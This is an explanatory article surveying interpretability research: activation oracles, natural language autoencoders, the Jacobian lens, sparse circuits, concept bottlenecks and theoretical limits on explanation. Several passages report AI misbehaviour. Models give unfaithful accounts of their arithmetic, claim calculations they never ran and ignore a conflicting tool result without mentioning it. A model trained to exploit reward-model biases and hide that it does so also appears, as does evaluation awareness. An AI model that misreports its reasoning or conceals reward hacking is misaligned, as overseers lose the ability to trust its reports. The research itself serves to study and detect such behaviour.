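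They also compared GPT-5 mini's groups with human-made ones on 15 other graphs. Another language model had to pick out a group's member from ten features, using only a description of the group. It succeeded 67% of the time for the human-made groups and 83% for GPT-5 mini's groups made from the 100 most influential features. When it had to pick out the texts that activate a group, it succeeded about 82% of the time for both.

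The state-capital questions have an intermediate step that anyone could guess. To find less obvious ones, Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, which would have taken one person roughly six months to a year by hand. GPT-5.4 rated how interesting the graphs were, and people reviewed only the top ten, finding two worth reporting. In one, the text described a highway that begins to follow "the North", and Gemma continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active, although the text hadn't mentioned water. Gemma later completed the phrase as "Fork of the Flathead River", so the researchers hypothesize that it was preparing to mention a river before the word appeared.

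The automated labels worked less well on arithmetic, where they were too coarse to capture known structure. Patel and colleagues point out that their method doesn't account for where in the prompt a feature is active or how features affect each other, so GPT-5 mini names the parts of a circuit without using the connections between them.

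## Models that put internal activations into words

When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1 to the tens. But Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that tracing the computation revealed two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit.

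Suppose the first path narrows the sum to the range 88 to 97. If the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. The model doesn't need to carry a digit, because the tens digit comes from the rough estimate.

Carrying the 1 does give 95, so anyone who checked the model's explanation would find no mistake in it, but the tracing found a different method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such hints. If so, the two skills can develop separately.

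A model's explanation of how it reached an answer does sometimes match its internal computation. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 step by step, the tracing showed it using the square root of 64, as it had written. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. A reader could not have told from the text alone which account was accurate. Several groups therefore train models to describe activations directly, instead of asking a model how it reached an answer.

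### Questions about another model's activations

LatentQA, a method that Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains one language model to answer questions about the activations of another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes each training example as an activation, a question and an answer. A commercial language model writes a "control prompt" that gives the target model a known property, and also writes a question and answer about that property. The researchers run the target on the prompt and record its activations. They then train the answering model to give the known answer when it receives those activations and the question.

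*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example whose prompt asks for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the right answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics. Researchers can train only on questions like this, where they already know the answer, and have to hope that the model also learns to answer questions where they don't.

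The training seems to be necessary. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes inserting a document's averaged activations into a prompt for the same model, which had not been trained to read them. When asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. A different prompt recovered some of the topic, but 100 of 500 outputs became repetitive. The paper also reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its released code and trained model.

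*Activation Oracles* (2025), by Karvonen and colleagues, extends LatentQA to arbitrary questions. The researchers trained their oracles on the LatentQA conversations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the words just before or after an activation. The prediction task needs no human labels because the text already contains the answers. They then tested the oracles on models that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on information the prompt didn't mention. The oracles' training had not included activations from such models.

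Oracles still have serious faults. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists invented answers, vagueness and the lack of a way to verify that an answer is faithful. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked to explain a model's response to a question about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up a reason about memorable brand names. These oracles used a minimal training recipe, so better-trained ones may invent less.

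The same approach can train a model to explain its own computations, if the explainer starts as a copy of the target. For example, researchers have trained models on the labels of sparse autoencoder features. The explainer is again trained to give a known answer, so mistakes in the labels carry over into its explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose also training on the outcomes of experiments, such as how replacing an activation affects the target's answer. These outcomes are better training data than labels because anyone can rerun the experiments.

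### A description that has to rebuild the activation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions or known answers for its main stage of training. It consists of two language models. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Here "activation" means the whole list of numbers at one layer for one token. If h is the original list and ĥ the rebuilt one, training tries to reduce

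loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − loss / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose that guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.5 and rebuilding from descriptions gives 0.15. The score is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

Both models begin as copies of the target. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation from the middle of a network as input. To get it started, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next word. The verbalizer learned to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists. This brought the score to about 0.3 to 0.4. Then the verbalizer wrote several descriptions of each activation, and training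 favoured the ones from which the reconstructor could best recover the activation. The finished NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This procedure does not reward sentences for being true, or even readable, so the two models could have developed a private code. In some early runs without the starting lists, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. To test for a code in the finished NLAs, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words must carry most of the information. However, the starting lists contain Opus 4.5's guesses about what goes on inside a language model, and the researchers accept that this introduces unknown biases.

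They also tested whether the descriptions could be used to recover facts they knew in advance, such as a user's occupation. Results improved during training on all five tests, though sometimes only a little. On one test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%.

Researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool and relied on that answer. This account was supported by an attribution graph, which showed that features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model read the problem.

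An NLA's description of one token at one layer takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token in a 10,000-token conversation at that layer would produce about five million tokens of text. The researchers consider running an NLA on every token impractical at roughly this scale.

### Kings and chronicles that weren't in the text

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description wrongly stated that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to extract checkable claims from descriptions and compare them with the text. They report false claims at a "substantial rate" that stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about a text's theme were more accurate than claims about names or quotations.

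The training signal helps explain why these errors survive. Naming a Korean chronicle helps the reconstructor identify the subject as Korean history, even if the text never mentions that chronicle. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction most, followed by false claims related to the text, then unrelated false claims. The differences were too noisy to determine whether any particular claim was true. Repetition is a somewhat better guide, since true claims were more likely to appear in the descriptions of several nearby tokens.

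Unlike Anthropic, which found a flat rate of invented details, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that such details became more common as training went on. They studied Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models rather than Claude, which may account for the difference. They trace part of the problem to the goal of rebuilding a single activation, under which two quite different descriptions can earn the same reward.

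For example, suppose an activation is just one number. One description fits the values −1 and 1 equally often, while another fits 0 three-quarters of the time and −2 and 2 an eighth of the time each. For both descriptions, the best single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so training on that error favors neither. Lek and colleagues instead used a signal that accounts for the whole range of possible activations. This signal kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in invented details.

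All these checks concern claims about the text. A statement such as "the model suspects a test" is harder to verify because there is no passage to compare it with. An NLA that produces made-up quotations may also produce false reports of suspicion, and we can't infer how common those reports are from how often it misquotes.

### How much of an activation a model can report

Another way to read activations is to calculate which words they make a model more likely to use. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July, did this for several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations at one layer affects the final layer, for the current token and all later ones. It then averages the result over a thousand prompts:

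J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

word scores = W · J · h

W holds the weights that the model normally uses to turn its final activations into scores for the next token, and the formula leaves out a rescaling step. The formula averages over prompts because a single prompt would mix which words an activation generally makes the model more likely to produce with the activation's particular effect in that prompt. The result is a ranked list of single tokens. For a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the list includes "spider", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

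About 25 tokens are typically active at once in the layers where the method works, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. To test whether this small part has a special role, the researchers split the pattern for a concept into a part that these tokens could express and a remainder. The expressible part held only about 6–7% of the pattern's variance.

They then swapped concepts in two kinds of task. In one, the model had chosen something, such as a sport, and was about to name it. A swap from soccer to rugby counted as a success if "rugby" became one of the model's five most likely answers. In the other, the model had to work out an unstated intermediate step, and the swap had to change its top answer to match the new concept. For instance, a swap from spider to ant should change the answer from 8 legs to 6.

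| What the researchers swapped | Naming a choice | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Token patterns from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| Expressible part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the expressible part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

So the small expressible part has most of the effect on what the model reports and on how it answers questions that need an intermediate step. The bottom row suggests that the rest works mostly by changing the expressible part later.

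Much of the model's processing happens outside the activations that this method puts into words. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model continued a text with lines of about 46 characters and broke its own lines in roughly the right place, although the list of words read from its activations contained no numbers. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked for the line length, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. The same swap didn't move the line breaks.

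The model therefore uses a line length that it doesn't put into words unless asked. The same may be true of addition. Swaps of small number words often failed, and the researchers can't tell whether the model calculates with small numbers outside the expressible part or represents them in a way the lens misses.

The 10% figure measures variance, which the swaps show isn't the same as importance. It also covers only concepts with a single-token name, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related, and the researchers can't make sense of some entries.

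The 60–80% of variance that NLAs explain in words and the upper limit of 10% on what a model can express measure different things. The lens identifies what the model is disposed to output, using a couple of dozen tokens. An NLA has hundreds of tokens and can describe anything that helps to rebuild the activation, including grammar and the exact wording of the input.

### Reading the activation or guessing from the prompt

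A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can score highly by copying the input, without any insight into what the model does with the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an NLA that received the activations of 12 consecutive tokens and scored about 0.8. Its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. When the researchers trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens, with no description, it scored 0.64. They don't consider the copying a major problem at present, because the NLA's results on other tests held up.

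Question-answering oracles have the same weakness. An oracle can reconstruct the prompt from the activations and then answer as any reader of the prompt could. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five of their tests. A fair test therefore needs information that isn't in the prompt, which *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) calls privileged information.

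*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes adding the pattern for a known concept to a model's activations and asking the model what it notices. Models sometimes identified the concept, which they couldn't have guessed from the prompt because only the activations had changed. Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with patterns from their lens, and the model named the added concept in most trials.

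Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a similar test for claims that a model suspects it is being evaluated. When they rewrote the prompts to seem more realistic, such claims became less common or stayed the same on all eleven sets of prompts. That is weak evidence, because someone guessing from the prompt would also be less likely to mention a test. Stronger evidence came from adding or subtracting a pattern for "this is a test" inside the model. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the pattern made the claims more common and subtracting it made them less common, even where the model never wrote about being tested.

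Researchers can also edit a description and turn it back into an activation. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, turned both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then used "mouse" or "house" as its rhyme about half the time. Adding the idea of a mouse might have had this effect by itself, so a second experiment is more informative. The researchers asked for an odd number in a prompt that also revealed a reward for even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on Anthropic's public service.

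Training can also plant information in a model. The researchers studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on fabricated documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. This version had then learned to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. The NLA's training text didn't include the documents, yet its descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study, even for generic prompts. The verbalizer may have read this information from the activations, but it could also have recalled it from its own weights, because it started as a copy of the same Haiku. Giving it activations from an ordinary Haiku would help to distinguish these explanations. If its descriptions still named the study, the information would be coming from the verbalizer's weights.

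The most useful result came from an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. They later found such examples in the training data, where anyone with access could check them.

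### What the weights would do on another prompt

These methods translate activations, so they describe a model's state on inputs someone has chosen. From a perfect description of Haiku's activations for 36 + 59, a reader might learn that the sum is in the nineties and ends in 5, but would not learn how the weights turn 6 and 9 into 5, or whether they do the same for 47 + 38. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs can't currently reveal the algorithms a model uses or how its representations combine across layers.

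As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes, each NLA also reads just one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. The choice of layer can determine what the NLA finds. For the Haiku with the hidden goal, explanations from a layer just before the midpoint mentioned reward models, while those from the usual depth mentioned only particular biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes.

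Descriptions can still help researchers study a change in the weights. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA trained for one model works almost as well on lightly fine-tuned versions of it. Researchers can therefore run the same prompts through the original model and a fine-tuned version and compare the descriptions. But if the fine-tuning added a secret trigger that changes the model's behaviour, the comparison may not reveal it unless a prompt contains the trigger.

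## A language model trained with few connections

The simplest way to shorten an explanation of a network's weights is to have fewer weights to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are exactly zero. A zero weight is a missing connection and needs no explanation.

The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, trained models with a design close to GPT-2's on Python code. After every training step, the program kept the weights farthest from zero in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at first, then removed more of them over the first half of training. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. The researchers reasoned that spreading a concept over many neurons takes many connections, so a model with few connections would be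 less likely to do it.

To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code. For each task, a second procedure leaves the weights alone and learns which units to keep, making this sum small:

task loss + λ·(number of units kept)

Pruning freezes every unit outside the circuit at its average activation. The researchers usually pruned until the loss reached 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary ("dense") model that predicted code about equally well. The circuits were also necessary, since the model did very badly on the task when the researchers removed only the circuit.

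### Closing a string

In Python, a piece of text such as "hello" must end with the same kind of quotation mark it began with. After `print("hello`, the model has to predict a double quotation mark rather than a single one.

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Each place in the list is a channel. The circuit for quotation marks uses five channels, two neurons and one attention head, a single unit of the attention step. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes four steps, and the paper's diagram gives the numbers of the units:

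1. The opening mark activates one of two channels, 205 and 207. One stands for single marks and the other for double marks.
2. Neurons 863 and 2790, in the first layer, turn these into two more useful signals. Channel 985 is positive for either kind of mark. Channel 460 is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the text, attention head 82 in layer 10 gives the most weight to the token where channel 985 is positive. It copies that token's value from channel 460 into channel 83 of the last token.
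4. If the copied value is positive, the model closes with a double mark. If it is negative, the model closes with a single mark.

A simplified version with made-up numbers shows why this works. Let d be 1 for an opening double mark and s be 1 for an opening single mark, with both at 0 for every other token. Then

mark = d + s

type = d − s

weight of token j = e^(8·mark_j) / Σ_i e^(8·mark_i)

copied value = Σ_j weight_j · type_j

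If a single mark opens the text and four other tokens are present, the mark gets a weight of 2,981/2,985, or 0.999. The copied value is −0.999, so the model closes with a single mark. With 200 other tokens the weight falls to 0.94, but the copied value is still negative, so the model still closes with a single mark.

In words, the model finds the opening quotation mark, copies its type to the end and closes with a matching mark. The full diagram has 12 nodes and nine connections. Few explanations of a trained language model are this short and trace every weight they use, but this one covers a single narrow task. It uses only nine of the 41 connections between the circuit's main components and the rest of the network. In ordinary code, channel 83 is consistently positive inside double-quoted text, negative inside single-quoted text and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues picked this example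 for its clarity, and some of the circuit's other nodes are less consistent.

### Two mistakes predicted from a circuit

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and uses a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. With a hypothetical cut-off of 0.15, two open brackets in 10 tokens would average 0.2, so the model would close with two brackets, while one open bracket would average 0.1, so it would close with one.

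If the explanation is right, the model should mistake a simple list for a nested one when an earlier comment contains a stray bracket. It should also mistake a long nested list for a simple one, because two brackets in 40 tokens average only 0.05. Gao and colleagues found both mistakes in the complete model, and dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. These results are better evidence than the pruning score, because the researchers predicted failures on inputs they hadn't used to find the circuit.

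But this circuit is harder to isolate. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts the researchers left out of the description add another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task in advance. They chose three circuits that looked simple, and interpreting each by hand took about a day.

### The price, and a bridge to ordinary models

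Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so they waste most of their work when only a few scattered weights in a block are nonzero. In a model of fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has both smaller circuits and better predictions, but the researchers haven't managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones.

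Leo Gao, who led the project, calls the special training "a terrible cost" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. He accepts it because it makes the circuits clean.

The group therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained "bridges" that translate activations between the two models before each attention step and each neuron layer. They also trained the sparse model to work in a hybrid, in which one model computes the early layers and the other computes the rest. The researchers then changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model from "double" to "single", translated the change and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close with a single quote mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect.

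So the dense model has something that works like the quote-type channel. But the experiment doesn't show that the dense model computes the quote type in the same steps, and the circuit was supposed to explain those steps. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) aims instead to extract circuits from ordinary models, without training a sparse one from scratch.

### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

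*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits here too, but the circuits didn't always match what the models were doing.

Drori tested whether pruning could find a circuit for an absurd task, continuing with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. It found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. If pruning can produce a small circuit for a task the model never learned, a small circuit that scores well may not be one the model uses.

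Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". If the sentence names one man and one woman, two rules give the right pronoun: match the gender of the first name, or choose the opposite gender from the second. Drori pruned on such sentences. When both names have the same gender, only the first rule works. The complete model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those sentences, but many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that almost always got them wrong. These circuits were readable, but they described a rule that the complete model can't have been relying on.

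Drori blames the pruning rather than the sparse training. He also set removed units to zero instead of their average, which made circuits smaller and possibly less faithful. With averages, even the choice between "he" and "she" took around 100 nodes. His results don't refute the quotation-mark circuit, but they mean the 16-fold difference should be measured again with a better pruning method. Gao and colleagues admit their circuits fail a stricter test, in which any two activations an explanation treats as equivalent must be interchangeable.

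Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid pruning by studying one weight at a time. They set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "inside a number that starts with 20". To test the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies and calculate

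recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

If the normal loss is 2.000, removing the weight raises the loss to 2.010, and restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers it to 2.002, then the recovery is 0.8. A rule passes if it recovers at least 0.75 of the increase in loss, its opposite recovers no more than 0.25, and the rule applies to no more than half of all tokens.

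On new text, 15.0% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model reliably passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model. These models differ in much more than sparsity, so a fairer comparison is between two of Drori's models with the same design, where 9.6% passed in the sparse one and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights easier to describe, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description that works. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

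### Deciding through named concepts

Another way to build in an explanation is to make a network decide in words. A concept bottleneck model first estimates whether an image shows each of a list of named concepts, such as "yellow legs" or "blue wings". It then uses only those estimates to choose an answer, such as "barn swallow". The last step is often a simple sum:

score for a class = Σ_k w_k · c_k

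Here c_k is the estimate for concept k and w_k is its weight for that class. Anyone can see which concepts determined the answer, provided that each estimate measures the concept it is named after.

Concept scores often carry extra information, which researchers call leakage. Suppose two species have blue wings, and the network gives "blue wings" a score of 0.95 for one and 0.85 for the other. Both scores mean "probably yes", but the last step can use the difference to tell the species apart. The explanation would then be "blue wings", although the decision depended on something else. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a network encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps to predict "male".

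*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces leakage to such graded estimates, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that weaker leakage also occurs when each concept can only be yes or no. Some designs include a side channel that bypasses the named concepts, which *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts as a direct route for leakage.

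With enough concepts, the names can be meaningless. If a network has two activations, a and b, we could define the "concepts" teapot = a + b and Tuesday = a − b. We can recover a and b by adding and subtracting these and halving the results, so the last step still has all the information in the original activations. This is why earlier researchers could replace the concept names with random words and keep similar accuracy.

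De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the problem in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. They use a sparse autoencoder to find concepts that a trained image network has learned. A language model that can also read images names each concept and marks which of about 1,000 pictures contain it. The researchers then train a new bottleneck on those labels, because a name is only a guess about what the autoencoder's feature detects. They also limit the last step so that, on average, five concepts account for at least 95% of a class's score.

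| Task | Original network | New bottleneck | Best earlier bottleneck tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet objects | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The explanations can be useful for correcting mistakes. When the model mistook one skin lesion for a basal cell carcinoma, the main reason was the concept "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero corrected the answer. But models with random words for concepts still did much better than chance, so some information leaks even with this limit. The step from pixels to concepts is as opaque as before. A "blue wings" unit might respond to blue sky, just as the X-ray network responded to metal tokens.

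### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that people who make high-stakes decisions shouldn't use opaque models with explanations attached. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that a fully faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary, because people could use the explanation instead. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a person who receives it can't tell whether her case is among the other 10%.

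An explanation can also match a model's outputs without correctly describing how the model produces them. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, with a formula that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history, so the formula could fit well even if COMPAS used only those two.

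Her alternative for COMPAS is a set of three rules based on age and the number of past crimes, which predicts reoffending equally well. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them, the share of forms with at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

and an opaque score makes these errors hard to notice.

Rudin says this usually works for structured data, such as tables whose columns already have a clear meaning. In her project on electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped more, because it exposed mistakes in the data. Her argument is strong for cases like the refused phone contract. If a few readable rules predict unpaid bills as well as a network does, the customer can check the decision herself, without anyone having to choose between Shapley values and LIME to explain it.

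Photographs and text are harder, because a single pixel or token has no fixed meaning that a short rule could use. Rudin thinks image networks can become somewhat more readable without losing accuracy, and Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 may be an example if its neurons are as clear as he says. But the new concept bottlenecks lose three to seven percentage points of accuracy, and De Santis says in MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* that opaque models still do better. The gap between readable and opaque models is much larger for language, because sparse models are so expensive to train.

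Her objection to partial explanations is also weaker here, because it applies to a second model that imitates the first and might replace it. The bracket circuit only closes lists, so it couldn't replace a language model, but researchers could use it to predict which lists the full model would get wrong.

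## Whether a faithful explanation must be too long to use

Researchers can put parts of a network into words, but nobody has explained a whole language model. Some critics think nobody ever will, because a complete explanation would be too long for a person to use. Their argument has three premises:

1. A complete explanation has to determine everything the network does.
2. A network that does well in a complicated world has no short description.
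3. People can use only short explanations.

If all three are true, people have to choose between complete explanations and usable ones.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a popular version of this argument. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while researchers want an explanation that a person can grasp, ideally one that fits in short-term memory. The article argues that a paragraph is unlikely to capture such a model's behaviour, and suggests that if one could, the model never needed to be so complex. It quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who argued in 2018 that if simple rules could detect a pedestrian in an image, someone would have solved that problem long ago.

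A usable explanation can be much longer than a paragraph, since people learn from textbooks and repair aircraft with very long manuals. The size of the weights file is also a poor guide to how long an explanation must be. The network that adds modulo 113 has about 227,000 weights and biases, but a formula with ten numbers accounts for 95% of the variance in its scores.

### Five weeks of reading

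At ten words each, explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL would come to about 3.1 million words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute could read them all in 205 hours, or about five 40-hour weeks. But these explanations don't cover the model's 1.5 billion weights. At one word per weight, the reading would take more than 11 years without a break.

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) make a similar calculation for a model's raw weights. Someone who read English text day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so a small model with a billion weights, stored in the usual 16 bits each, would take about four years to read. No one could memorise the weights, since the world record for reciting pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

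A model's code and weights are already a complete and faithful explanation, since anyone who has them can calculate everything the model does. The question is whether a much shorter explanation could also be complete and faithful.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The string "01" repeated a million times is two million characters long, but a one-line program can print it. A record of two million random coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. There are 2ⁿ possible records of n flips, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than 10 bits shorter than the record, so fewer than one record in 1,000 has such a program.

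Suzuki and Wang use a version of this measure that takes the input into account. They write C(y | x) for the length of the shortest program that produces the output y when given the input x. Let Q(y | x) be the probability that a network assigns to y, and let L be the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of what the network does with x. Then they prove that

−log Q(y | x) + L + 2·log(L + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

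where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the network, the input or the output. An explanation counts as completely faithful if a program fixed in advance can use it to calculate the network's output probabilities to any precision.

The first term is the logarithm of what Suzuki and Wang call perplexity, and it is small when the network gives the right output a high probability. The term is 0 bits if that probability is 1 and 10 bits if it is 1/1,024. On average over the inputs and outputs that occur in the world, log perplexity plus explanation length must be at least the complexity of the output given the input, apart from small terms. If that complexity is high and the perplexity is low, the explanation has to be long.

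The proof uses the explanation to compress the output. Given the explanation, a program can calculate how likely each output is, then assign short codes to likely outputs and long codes to unlikely ones, using about −log Q(y | x) bits for y. The explanation and the code together are enough to reproduce y, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program that reproduces y, apart from the small terms.

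The theorem also covers explanations of a network's mechanism. Suzuki and Wang note that the same limit applies if we count the internal activations as part of the output.

### One label, coin flips and a phone book

The theorem barely limits how short a faithful explanation of a single classification can be, whether of an X-ray or a refused phone contract. If a network always labels a particular X-ray "pneumonia", that word is a completely faithful explanation by Suzuki and Wang's definition, because it determines the output for that X-ray. With 1,000 possible classes, a label takes about 10 bits, which is less than two characters of ordinary text.

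Longer outputs can require longer explanations, but output length alone doesn't make them necessary. The table compares three made-up tasks, assuming the network does each as well as possible and ignoring the small terms.

| Correct output | Complexity of the output | Log perplexity | Minimum explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no label | at most 1 bit | 0 bits | at most 1 bit |
| 1,000 new coin flips each time | about 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | about 0 bits |
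| The same 1,000 random bits each time | about 1,000 bits | 0 bits | about 1,000 bits |

"Flip a fair coin 1,000 times" explains the second network completely, because a complete explanation doesn't have to include a way to predict random flips. The third network has stored an arbitrary list, so a complete explanation must contain the list. The theorem therefore matters most for outputs that are both complicated and predictable, such as memorised facts. Suzuki and Wang make the related point in their appendix that if we replace the complexity in their inequality with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the outputs are on average, it no longer implies anything about the length of the explanation.

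A network can also need a long explanation when each of its answers is simple. Suppose a network has memorised a phone book with a million random ten-digit numbers. Each number takes about 33 bits, so an explanation of one answer can be very short. But a request for all the numbers produces an output of about 33 million bits. An explanation of the whole network must be at least that long, apart from the small terms, because it has to cover this request too.

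Yet most people would say they understood this network once they learned that it finds a name in a list and reads out the number next to it. The list makes the complete explanation long, but they could look up entries when they needed them. A language model's knowledge of capital cities might also divide into a short method and a long list, though its grammar or its judgement in a difficult conversation may not divide so neatly.

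### A theorem with an assumption inside it

Suzuki and Wang show what follows if the right outputs are complex, but not how complex a chatbot's right outputs are, which they say is practically impossible to calculate. They accept that if somebody found a short program that wrote as well as a language model, their theorem would be no obstacle to explaining it. They think this won't happen, because text generation didn't work well before large models, but they call this a hypothesis. Hinton's remark about pedestrians is the same kind of evidence. It makes a short description unlikely, but doesn't rule out a short program that nobody has found.

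A complicated world doesn't always require a complicated network either. In another proof, Suzuki and Wang construct cases where the true process is arbitrarily complex, yet a model with a much shorter explanation gets arbitrarily close to the best possible performance. The complexity is in a tiny difference between the probabilities of two outputs, which the model can ignore with almost no loss in performance. So the second premise depends on how much of the world's complexity a network has to capture to do well.

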